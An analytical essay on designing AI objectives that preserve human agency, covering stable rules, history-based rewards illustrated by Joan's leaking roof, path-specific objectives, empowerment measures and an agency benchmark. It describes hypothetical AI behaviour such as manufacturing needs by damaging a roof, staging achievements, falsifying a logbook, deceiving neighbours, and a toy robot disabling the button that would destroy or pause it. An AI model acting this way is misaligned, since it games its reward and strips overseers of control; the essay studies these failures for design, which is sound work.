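Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already described such rules as more like laws of nature than legal regulations. As an example of a present rule he dislikes, he says that people grow old, weaken and die. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), he adds that the rules should be the same for everyone and that penalties should be proportionate to mistakes. For example, touching a hot stove might give you a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds wouldn't put you in a wheelchair for life.

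Hick wanted dependable laws too, but he thought they had to allow for real danger and defeat. These two requirements are separate. "Anyone who falls from a height floats to the ground" could be a regular law, and engineers could design buildings around it. Climbing would take less courage, but the world would still be intelligible, unlike one with Hick's unreliable gravity. His argument therefore leaves plenty of room for a milder world than ours. He says only that a world without our particular dangers would need others in their place. *God and the problem of evil* argues that soul-making cannot justify the kinds or the amount of evil we see.

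Stable rules don't always leave people in charge, either. The rule "Everyone who makes less than a million dollars receives the difference" is stable, easy to understand, and the same for everyone, but it makes Maya's work as irrelevant as the AI's secret forecast did. The proposal must also require that what people end up with varies with what they do, as it does with the flat gift.

Simplicity may be harder to achieve than it looks. A reader of *Free to Optimize* pointed out that people tend to want improvements to complicated things. Even a rule that small children never drown requires something that can recognize children and drowning, and people might feel that an alien mind was watching them. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only what the rule does, not the process behind it. That seems right for drowning but less convincing for a rule against cruelty, because people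 often disagree about what counts as cruel.

Reliable help can also weaken people who know about it. Yudkowsky mentions children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, some of whom never find a reason to do anything. Hick made a religious version of this crowding-out claim. *Problem of Evil* quotes him as saying that creatures made in God's immediate presence, fully aware of his power and goodness, would have no independence from him. An AI could avoid the problem by keeping its help secret, but Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. A public rule avoids the deception, but if it is too generous, it can still leave some people without a reason to do anything.

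### Who sets the rules, and who fails under them

Somebody has to choose the rules, and whoever does has enormous influence over everyone's life. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that humanity should choose, through an AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. It would also try to give its programmers' opinions no more weight than anyone else's.

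Yudkowsky admits that this leaves much open. The programmers must still define what counts as a person's better-informed wish, and, as he writes, "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A majority might choose rules that a minority hates. Infants have no developed wishes about this, so others must decide what sort of people they should grow into. One reader of *Free to Optimize* said that he wanted fundamental choices, "not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up." The complaint is fair, although people already live under laws of nature that they did not choose and that can kill them.

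It might help if people could change the rules later, but rules that are easy to change aren't stable. Mackie discusses a similar problem about parliaments. If Parliament can pass a law that no future parliament may repeal, future parliaments aren't sovereign, and if it can't, there is a law it has no power to make. An AI isn't omnipotent, so it could perhaps bind itself never to touch the rules again, but then any mistake in them would be permanent. If it kept the power to correct mistakes, people would have to trust it not to use that power for anything else.

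Rules that are the same for everyone will also suit some people badly. In a discussion of *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reader suggested that the rules could be adapted to each person without that person choosing them. Someone who only wants to play the flute might start life with a flute and find all her rewards in playing it. That would be kinder than making her earn the flute by singing. But an AI that writes separate rules for each person is close to managing each person's life again.

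The hardest cases are people who ruin their lives under good rules. Hick concedes that hardship often produces resentment, fear and broken character instead of courage, and that soul-making must therefore continue after death to succeed more than partially. An AI can't promise anyone an afterlife, so if a man ruins himself at forty under rules it chose knowing that some people would, it can't assure him that things will get better later.

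There are two ways to soften this. The rules could include a floor, set well below what most people are aiming for, so that nobody starves and most effort still makes a difference. Or the AI could make exceptions in emergencies. Hick's argument against exceptions is about a world where they happen constantly. People at a beach with a lifeguard still learn to swim and need to respect the current. If a child is drowning and the AI could save her without upsetting anyone else's plans, the value of a world without meddling seems a very poor reason to let her drown.

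### Choosing rules by their results

Even if the AI accepts all this and never intervenes once the rules are in place, it may still have steered everyone. If it can forecast each person's life under a million different sets of rules, it can choose the set under which Maya becomes a baker, her sister moves to Canada and Smith refuses his bribe. It would then be like the creator Molina described, though it could truthfully say that it had left everyone alone.

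Doing nothing doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. An AI that wanted Maya to have exactly $999,750 would give her no money, and she would live just as if it didn't exist. If the AI would have corrected any other result, she had no more control over the total than she did with the top-up. But if it was merely pleased with the total, and would have done nothing no matter what she chose, it seems absurd to say that it took away her control over her life. So to count as steering, the AI must have been prepared to act differently to get the result, and not just have foreseen and liked it.

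An AI choosing rules would have picked different ones if it had disliked the forecast, so it matters which forecasts it used. A government that lowers a speed limit may expect 200 fewer deaths a year. It is steering the number of deaths without knowing who the 200 are, and each driver's safety still depends partly on how she drives. It would be different if officials had a list of names and tried out speed limits until the right people survived. The same distinction would apply to an AI rewarded for what people do themselves, or for increasing some measure of how much people can bring about.

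An AI could choose rules by their overall effects, such as how many people die young or get a second chance after a failure, and refuse to look at how the rules would turn out for anyone in particular. Examiners do something similar when they mark papers without names. They could find out whose paper is whose but choose not to, and students accept their marks more readily as a result. Examiners can show students that the names are covered, and Maya would need a similar way to check what the AI had looked at before it chose the rules, because its word alone wouldn't be enough.

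## Objectives that look at history: one roof repaired three ways

The AI that gave Maya $250 aimed at a total in her bank account and would have accepted any route to it. A designer who dislikes this could tell an AI to rank the routes as well. Similarly, in historical accounts of autonomy, whether a desire is autonomous depends partly on how the person came to have it. But it isn't obvious that anyone can write such an objective, or that an optimizer following it would behave any better.

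An end-state objective ranks outcomes only by how things are once everyone has finished acting. A history objective ranks whole sequences of states and actions, so it can rank one outcome above another even if both end in the same state. The economist Amartya Sen drew much the same distinction in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), between a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, and a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it and who did the choosing. He imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but who wouldn't rush to take it herself. She would sit in the same chair either way, but Sen thinks she can still be maximizing something, as long as we let her preferences cover comprehensive outcomes.

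### Joan's roof

Suppose Joan's roof is leaking. A sound roof is worth 10 units to her, and each day of leaking subtracts 1. The repair would take ten days if she worked it out alone, five if her AI taught her, and one if the AI did it for her.

| Who mends the roof | Days of leaking | End state only | Minus the cost of leaking | Plus a bonus A for Joan's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | A |
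| The AI | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Joan, taught by the AI | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 + A |

An AI whose objective covers only the end state has no reason to prefer any of the three repairs. If its objective also counts the days of leaking, which are already part of the history, it mends the roof itself. If the designer then adds a bonus A for Joan's own work, the AI teaches her when A exceeds 4, because teaching lets the roof leak for four extra days.

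Leaving Joan to struggle alone is never the best option here, because teaching her saves five days and earns the same bonus. Someone who thinks being taught makes the repair less of an achievement could give a larger bonus for unaided work. The AI would then leave her alone only if the two bonuses differed by more than 5.

The right size for A depends on Joan. She may have wanted to learn roofing for years, or she may have a new baby and want the dripping to stop. A designer who picks one value of A for everybody will get it wrong for many people, but that is an ordinary difficulty, and asking people would largely solve it.

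### Breaking it again

If A is 6, teaching scores 11 and the AI's own repair scores 9, so the AI teaches Joan. She mends the roof, is proud of it, and could now do the same job in two days.

If the objective gives the bonus for every repair, the AI has a reason to climb up at night and loosen some tiles. The roof leaks for two days, which subtracts 2, and Joan's repair adds 6, so the AI gains 4. If it does this every week, it gains 208 in a year. We can call this manufactured need, because the AI creates a problem so that somebody can solve it.

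The AI can also exploit the bonus on the original leak. It could do nearly all the work in a day, leave one tile off, and call Joan up to place it. If the objective credits the repair to whoever finishes it, the total is 9 + 6 = 15, more than the 11 for teaching her. The achievement is staged, but Joan may believe she mended her roof, much as the doctor in the tank believed she had found a cure.

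Reducing the bonus doesn't help much. At 2 or less, the AI gains nothing by breaking the roof, but it also has no reason to teach Joan, since that takes a bonus of more than 4. A bonus that varied with the job would do better. It would have to be more than the extra leaking that Joan's repair causes and less than the total leaking. That puts it between 4 and 5 for her first repair, and between 1 and 2 once she can do in two days what the AI does in one.

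This works only because it assumes that mending a roof is never worth the leak that made it necessary. That seems true of roofs, but people often value overcoming an obstacle more than they would value its absence. Joan might buy a ruined cottage for the pleasure of restoring it, and nobody would accuse her of manufacturing a need, or at least not as a complaint. If the AI ruined a cottage for her, she would be furious. So the objective has to attend to who chose the obstacle as well as to what it cost. (Hick's creator faces the same complaint on a larger scale, if courage is worth more than the dangers that call for it.)

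### Three ways to fix the objective

A designer could refuse the AI credit for meeting any need it created, replace the bonus with rules the AI must not break, or use a path-specific objective, which gives no reward for influence along a chosen causal route. The table shows what the AI would gain from three kinds of bad behaviour, compared respectively with leaving a sound roof alone, replacing a cracked tile before a storm at no cost, and teaching Joan properly.

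| The AI's gain from | Bonus for every repair | No credit for damage it did | Rules instead of a bonus | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a sound roof | 4 | −2 | Forbidden | −2 |
| Ignoring a cracked tile | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Leaving Joan only the last tile | 4 | 4 | 4, if that counts as her repair | 4 |

Denying the AI credit for repairs to damage it caused stops it from loosening tiles, since the leak would lower its score and the repair would add nothing. But suppose it notices a cracked tile that will fail in the next storm. If it says nothing, Joan gets a leak to mend and the AI gets its 4 units, though it never touched the roof. The designer could count neglect as a way of creating needs. The AI would then get no credit for any leak it could have prevented, and for a capable AI that might be every leak, including the ones it was right to leave for Joan.

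Rules avoid the need for a bonus. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick used the term "side constraint" for a limit on how someone may pursue their goals, rather than a goal to promote. The AI's constraints might be not to damage roofs and not to mend a roof that its owner wants to mend. It would still have a reason to teach Joan, because teaching scores 5 and leaving her alone scores 0, but it would have no reason to give her more leaks.

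However, the AI must obey these constraints even when breaking them would do much more good. If water starts running into the fuse box, the AI has to stand by while Joan looks for her hammer, unless the designer thought of an exception. The rule about mending also applies only while Joan wants to do the job. An AI that talked her out of wanting to do it could then do the repair itself and score 9 instead of 5. To prevent that, the designer would need another rule about changing what people want, which raises the same difficulties as the case of the comedies that put Nina off the violin.

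### Ignoring one causal route

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are one example. In their method, the designer picks a default action, such as doing nothing, and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it. The AI then scores each possible action as if the delicate part would develop that way regardless. The AI may still affect the delicate part, but it can't raise its score by doing so.

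Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, expects no reward from it, and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

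For Joan's roof, we can treat damage as the delicate part when calculating the bonus, while still penalizing the AI for every day the roof actually leaks. The AI must calculate the bonus as if it had done nothing. If it considers loosening some tiles, it expects two days of leaking and no bonus, because the roof would otherwise be sound and Joan would have nothing to mend. With the cracked tile, doing nothing would lead to a leak and a repair by Joan, so the calculation includes her bonus whether or not the AI replaces the tile. Replacing it prevents two days of leaking, so the AI replaces it. The path-specific objective therefore deals with neglect, which the simpler rule about credit did not.

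The designer has to draw the boundary around what counts as delicate in the right place. Suppose she treats the whole condition of the roof as delicate, including whether anyone has mended it. The AI could then mend the roof alone and still collect the bonus, because it calculates the bonus as if the roof were still leaking and Joan later fixed it. Mending the roof alone would score 15 and teaching would score 11, so the objective would no longer serve the purpose she added it for.

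Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. It removes the incentive to cause damage but doesn't prevent damage as a side effect, so an AI fitting a solar panel may still crack some tiles. In their simulation of a system that recommends articles, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Experiments generally can't establish how much of an action's effect travels along a particular route unless the effect takes a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. This may be manageable for a roof, but applying the method to Joan's friendships would require predicting how they would have gone without the AI.

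A later proposal, *MONA* (2025), instead limits how far ahead the AI looks for reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize reward, which gives it an incentive to influence every later state and reward. MONA limits that incentive to the state and rewards that directly follow the agent's current action, including a reward for an overseer's approval. The agent gains nothing tonight from a bonus that Joan will earn on Thursday, so it leaves the tiles alone. For the same reason, it won't teach her unless the overseer approves of teaching, so the overseer has to judge what is good for Joan.

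### What rewards can express

Some of these aims may be impossible to turn into numbers at all. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. These depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. The paper considers three ways of specifying a task: listing the acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), ranking policies, and ranking sequences of states and actions. For each, it shows that there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward captures.

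Suppose Joan's fence needs mending as well, and she wants to do exactly one of the two jobs herself and doesn't mind which. The AI's reward depends only on the current job and who does it. For both ways of dividing the work to get the highest total reward, the total can't depend on who does the roof or who does the fence. The AI then gets just as much reward by doing both jobs, which Joan didn't want. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, and a simpler one in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

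Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and Markov rewards could express only some of these sets. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their paper also provides efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report failure otherwise.

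For the roof and the fence, the remedy is to add memory to the state. If the AI reaches the fence with a note of who repaired the roof, the reward can depend on that note. A reward machine does this systematically, using a short list of situations and rules for moving between them to track whatever past events affect the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has an example in which an agent earns 1 at a market if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum. With the machine's memory, ordinary learning algorithms can handle a reward that they otherwise couldn't. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) likewise notes that adding the machine's state to the agent's observations makes the environment Markovian.

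A machine for Joan's roof could have three states: sound, leaking after a storm, and leaking after something the AI did. Her repair would return the machine to "sound" from either leaking state, but the machine would give a reward of 6 only if the leak followed a storm.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a more general case, in which the reward at each step depends on all the agent's earlier observations and actions. But if ten different things can happen on each day of Joan's ten-day repair, there are ten billion possible histories, too many for a designer to score one by one. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubted that it is generally reasonable to try to learn rewards based on history.

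Rewarding an AI based on history also gives it an incentive to falsify the record. If its reward depends on a logbook that records who mended the roof, the AI can earn the reward by writing Joan's name in the logbook. The designer has to keep the record where the AI can't alter it, or treat the record itself as delicate.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples shows that no reward, however much history it takes into account, can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Suppose two AIs both teach Joan. One would have mended the roof in secret if she had given up, and the other would have let her fail. If Joan is certain not to give up, the two AIs produce the same history, so every objective that scores histories must score them equally. Yet this was the difference that seemed to matter with Maya, whose helper was ready to cancel the effect of her choices.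 To tell the two AIs apart, the designer has to examine what they would do if Joan gave up, perhaps in a simulation.

Later research describes these limits more exactly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for when Markov rewards can express tasks that have several objectives or involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest thinking of rewards as a language whose meaning lies in the preferences it expresses, so that a reward of 7, for example, means nothing by itself. They report a result by Bowling and colleagues (2023) that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences between policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how value accumulates over time.

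Abel and Ho also warn against combining behaviours when the aim is to combine goals. In their example, a rat that takes the average of its best routes to two small cheeses may miss both. An AI that averaged its plans for "mend the roof quickly" and "let Joan do it" might mend half the roof. If it combined the goals before planning, it could find that teaching her was better.

### Turning any theory into a ranking

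Philosophers have argued about a similar question under the name of consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends on how its outcome ranks against the alternatives. Many other moral theories also give weight to promises, rights or who does what. Douglas Portmore explains in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that we consequentialize such a theory by taking whatever it treats as relevant to the rightness of actions and making it relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. He argues that we can do this for any plausible theory.

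The outcome of an act can include everything that would be true if the act were performed, so the fact that Joan mended the roof is as much a part of the outcome as the dry ceiling. This helps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains why it isn't enough. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If broken promises simply make an outcome worse, one is better than two, and Abe should break his. Most people think he shouldn't. An AI that counted damaged roofs in the same way would damage one to stop a careless builder from damaging two.

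Consequentializers usually reply with a ranking relative to the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word and the others break theirs. The AI could likewise rank damage it does itself below damage done by builders. It would still have a reason to break one roof today if that prevented it from breaking two tomorrow, so the ranking may need to depend on the time as well. Philosophers disagree about whether a consequentialist can plausibly explain that dependence.

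Some theories may resist being consequentialized. Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This*, argues that one example is a view on which a person can face a choice where every option is wrong. A ranking that always has a top option can't represent that view. One reply is to allow cyclic rankings, but an optimizer can't do much with a cycle, since every option in it ranks below another. Paul Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, argues that the method fails even for standard forms of Kantian and virtue ethics, because it either leaves out something important to those theories or includes it and no longer yields a substantive form of consequentialism.

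In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. A. Schroeder thinks the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, even if we can. Critics say a consequentialized theory gets the explanation backwards, since a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. A designer might not mind this, as long as the AI behaves well. Some philosophers take a similar approach. Seth Lazar consequentializes moral rules to apply decision theory to them under uncertainty, without claiming that the ranking of outcomes explains why the rules are right.

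The more serious problem for a designer is that the most reliable way to rank outcomes requires knowing which acts are permitted. We rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. If we already know that the AI may teach Joan and may not loosen her tiles, we can produce a ranking that agrees. But we can't use the ranking to work out what the AI ought to do about the cracked tile, because somebody has to decide that before we can rank the outcomes.

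### Whether Joan did it

If an objective includes both a sound roof and Joan's having mended it, an AI that simply adds up these goods will still break her roof so that she can mend it. A complete list of goods can therefore fail as an objective, even when it includes facts about history, because it doesn't specify whether to produce more of the goods or only avoid interfering with them. A ranking of complete histories could in principle specify this, since a night when the AI loosened the tiles is a different history from a night when the wind did. A designer who could rank every history correctly would need to add very little, except about what the AI would have done in other circumstances. But she would then have answered nearly every question the list was meant to settle.

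The designer would also have to decide what counts as Joan's mending the roof. None of the three fixes prevents staged achievement, because they all assume that this is already settled. The designer could make the bonus proportional to Joan's share of the work, so that putting in one tile out of a hundred earned almost nothing. But if she measures the share in tiles, the AI can find the leak, plan the repair, and tell Joan through an earpiece where to put each tile. If that took two days, it would score 8 + 6 = 14, and teaching would still score 11. If she measures the share in hours, the AI can increase it by giving Joan a blunt saw, so that her part of the work takes longer.

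A camera on the chimney would show Joan laying every tile whether she was following her own plan or a voice in her ear. The difference matters by Bradford's standard, because if she was following the voice, she might have no idea how her work stops the leak. The AI could check whether she understands by asking her to mend the shed roof without help. It would then have a reason to prepare her for the test, but that would mean teaching her to mend roofs, so the incentive is fairly harmless. Passing still wouldn't prove that she had mended the house roof herself, since she might have learned by watching the AI do it.

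Joan's own opinion is useful evidence, but after the repair she could be as overconfident as the students with GPT Tutor, so it would be safer to ask her before the work starts. She might be glad to have the AI find the leak as long as she lays the tiles, or she might want to find the leak herself and think laying tiles is boring. There may be no exact amount of help at which a repair stops being hers, but people usually know which part of a job they would mind losing.

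## Assistants built to widen people's options

If it is too hard to decide how much of the roof repair must be Joan's own work, a designer could reward the AI for what Joan is able to do, regardless of what she then does. An AI that made her a competent roofer would score the same whether she fixed the leak, called a builder, or left it alone. Her achievements wouldn't raise its score, so it would have no incentive to stage them or to damage her roof so that she could repair it.

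### From information to goals

To build such an AI, the designer needs a measure of how much a person can do. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the amount of information a person's actions can carry about future states of the world. Suppose a woman in a room has four buttons. If each reliably does something different, someone who saw only the room afterwards could tell which one she had pressed. Her empowerment is then two bits, enough to distinguish four possibilities. If all four ring the same bell, or each does something at random, the observer can't tell anything about which one she pressed, and her empowerment is zero.

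Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants using approximations of this measure. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) explain that this approach is attractive because the assistant can help people without working out what they want. It only has to give their actions more influence over what happens.

But a thousand unlabelled buttons would give the woman almost ten bits of empowerment, even if she didn't know which one opened the door. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that the measure is not clearly connected to people's ability to attain goals, and that it ignores their mistakes. They build a different measure in two steps.

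The first step is to define goal-attainment capability. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Joan's roof is sound. Her capability for that goal is 1 if the roof is already sound. Otherwise, it is the probability that the roof would become sound if she wanted it to be, reduced a little for each time step she has to wait. The robot needs a model of how she would act if she wanted a sound roof, including how often she would make mistakes, but it doesn't need to know whether she wants one.

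The second step combines her capabilities for all possible goals into her individual power:

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Each C is her capability for one goal. The table gives some simple cases, ignoring delays.

| What she can do | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Get whichever of four results she wants, for certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |
| Try for any of eight results, with a 50% chance of success | 8 × 0.5² = 2 | 1 bit |
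| Get one fixed result, whatever she does | 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
| Get one of four results at random, whatever she does | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 | −2 bits |

Without the squaring, the first two cases would tie at 2 bits. Any exponent above 1 makes the robot prefer a few reliable options to many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2 mainly because it puts someone at the mercy of chance as far below zero as someone in full control is above it, as the last row shows.

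The robot's objective covers everyone in its world, now and later, and gives the most weight to the people with the least power. One parameter controls how strongly it favors them. If that parameter is 2, and four people can each choose between two guaranteed results, then nothing the robot does for three of them can make up for taking away the fourth person's choice.

Heitzig and Potham also have the robot favor high-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Their reason is the omission objection applied to their own proposal. They expect their measure to miss something important about power, which a robot that always maximized it might sacrifice.

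### Menus and second thoughts

Suppose a robot decides how many dishes to put on a menu, and a diner is 21 times as likely to order the dish she wants as any particular other dish. A longer menu gives her more goals she could attain, but she also orders a dish she doesn't want more often.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance she orders what she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 1.8 bits |
| 20 | 53% | 2.5 bits |
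| 100 | 18% | 1.6 bits |

A robot that maximized Klyubin's measure would offer as many dishes as possible. Heitzig and Potham prove that theirs would most likely stop at about 20. That is an improvement, but the diner still gets the wrong dish nearly half the time. Most people would surely prefer the menu of five. If we cube the capabilities instead of squaring them, the best menu has ten dishes and the diner gets what she wants 70 per cent of the time. So the exponent affects how much choice people get, and symmetry doesn't seem a good enough reason to fix it at 2.

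Their result about confirmation is more appealing. Suppose a woman wants the robot to do either A or B, gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and loses 1 per cent of the value with each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for either goal is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers don't match, her capability rises to 0.96, because the robot now acts on a wrong command only if she makes the same mistake twice. Asking a second time would lower her capability slightly, since it takes longer and gives her another chance to make a mistake, so the robot asks once and then does as she says.

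The robot would also make binding promises about its behaviour if it could, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Yudkowsky wanted stable rules for the same reason, but he had to add them to the AI's instructions, whereas the robot's promises follow from its objective.

Heitzig and Potham think the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them less able to attain their goals. For example, if two neighbours would each lend tools only to someone who lends in return, the robot might tell each that the other had already agreed to lend.

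These cases are all toy models, most with one person and a few possible actions. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot would teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition and don't derive it.

### Full power on the sofa

The intuition is doubtful, because a robot can give people power without teaching them anything. Suppose Joan's robot does whatever she tells it to, quickly and well. She tells it to fix the roof, and an hour later the roof is sound. Her capability for every goal of this kind is close to 1, so her power is about as high as it can be. But giving an order isn't difficult, so by Bradford's standard she has achieved very little, and she understands roofs no better than before. Maximizing her power therefore protects her choice among results, but not her achievement or understanding.

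A defender could reply that the measure allows for more goals than this. If the description of the world includes its history, "a sound roof that Joan mended" and "a sound roof that the robot mended" are different goals. Suppose Joan is certain to get the roof mended by the robot if she asks, but has only a 30 per cent chance of managing to mend it herself. Her power over these two goals is log₂ (1 + 0.09), or about 0.12 bits. If lessons raise her chance of mending it herself to 90 per cent, her power rises to 0.86 bits, so the robot has a reason to teach her.

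This seems to me a real advantage over paying a bonus for Joan's own repairs. The robot makes sure she could mend the roof, whether or not she ever does. Someone more worried about paternalism than achievement will say that this is exactly enough. Someone who thinks achievement matters will say that it is too little, because a town of trained roofers who never do any work contains no more achievement than a town of people without the skill. The crowding-out claim also covers the idle roofers, since nobody has taken their options away. If Joan's skill faded from disuse, her measured power would fall, and the robot would have some reason to keep her in practice, perhaps by being slow to obey.

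The designer must still make a list of goals, because she has to decide which ones count as different. If she distinguishes a hundred ways to tile a roof and only two kinds of friendship, the robot will put more effort into tiling. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every state in the robot's model of the world as a possible goal. But then whoever builds the model decides which goals count as different by choosing how much detail to put in it.

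They also admit that their objective doesn't do enough about dependence, and that reducing it would require "additional tweaks". One is to make the robot assume that it might break down, or even turn against people, at any step. Suppose it can equip Joan's workshop in one of two ways. Machines that only the robot can operate would let her get any of sixteen results by asking. Hand tools would let her get any of eight by herself. If the robot never fails, the machines give her 4 bits and the tools give her 3. If it breaks down, the machines give her 0 bits and the tools still give her 3. With the formula's other parameters set to 1, the robot chooses the hand tools if it estimates its chance of failure at more than 1 in 15.

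This reason weakens as the robot becomes more reliable. A robot that expects to fail once in a thousand times would install the machines, unless its designer made it greatly underestimate its own reliability. The robot also values Joan's skills only as insurance in case it fails, which isn't why most people want to be good at something.

Dependence also affects whether people can stop the robot. In another of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, people have one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. The robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently remove the power people get from its help. The more of their power comes from the robot, the more likely it is to disable the pause button too. Ruth could dismiss her adviser whenever she liked, but people who relied on this robot for nearly everything might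 be unable even to pause it.

### Help for one person, and the bystander in the corner

An assistant that considered only Tom's power would have a reason to give him the love potion. The potion would let him attain the goal "Clara loves me" at will, and the assistant wouldn't count Clara's loss.

Yang and colleagues studied a much simpler version of this problem, which they call bystander disempowerment. Their simulated worlds are five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a target square, and whenever one of them gets there, a new target appears somewhere else. Boxes and walls get in their way. The assistant can move boxes and receives rewards only for helping the user.

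The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment as how much information the bystander's actions carried about the state of the world three steps later, and compared it with the same world under an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than under the random assistant.

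| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where both assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps. The one that inferred goals did so whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move randomly when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already accounted for him and had less reason to stop him. It did harm in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the target for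 the rest of the run.

Some of these cases look more like a failure to help than like harm. In one layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner where the user's target never appears, and the assistant leaves the box there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would presumably move the box eventually, but the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. The percentages therefore depend partly on the choice of baseline. They also describe small simulated worlds whose inhabitants never adapt to what the assistant does.

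The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment and tested it on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased it in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached noticeably fewer targets. Instead of weighting both people equally, Heitzig and Potham's formula would favour whichever of them had less power. That seems right in Tom's case, since Clara would have very little power if she were drugged. In an office, it might lead a woman's own assistant to keep giving her meeting room to a colleague who had less power.

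### Six tests for chatbots

Nobody can calculate the power of a real chatbot's users in bits, so researchers look for chatbot behaviour that seems to support users' agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of such behaviour. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each chatbot's answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list. In one test, a statistics student wants help working out why a number keeps falling, but asks not to be told directly. An answer that explains it anyway loses seven points, and one that asks no guiding questions loses four.

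The researchers first tested 20 models and later reported results for 25. The table gives the average score for all 25 and the individual scores for four, in per cent.

| A high score means the chatbot | All 25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 24.2 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
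| Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1 | 14.5 | 53.9 | 34.9 | 56.2 |
| Corrects a false statement | 39.6 | 50.5 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Leaves big decisions to the user | 39.2 | 58.1 | 14.2 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Guides a learner without giving the answer | 33.5 | 48.3 | 32.0 | 62.0 | 32.8 |
| Declines to be a partner or a professional | 33.0 | 89.2 | 15.3 | 23.9 | 16.2 |

The newer models ask for missing information far more often than most older ones, twelve of which scored below 10 per cent. But on the last test, Anthropic's models fell from about 90 per cent to between 12 and 24 per cent within a year. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that support for agency doesn't automatically increase as models become more capable. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on the test of unusual values. A user in that test might say she cares more about palindromes than money, and these models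 tended to steer her back to the money.

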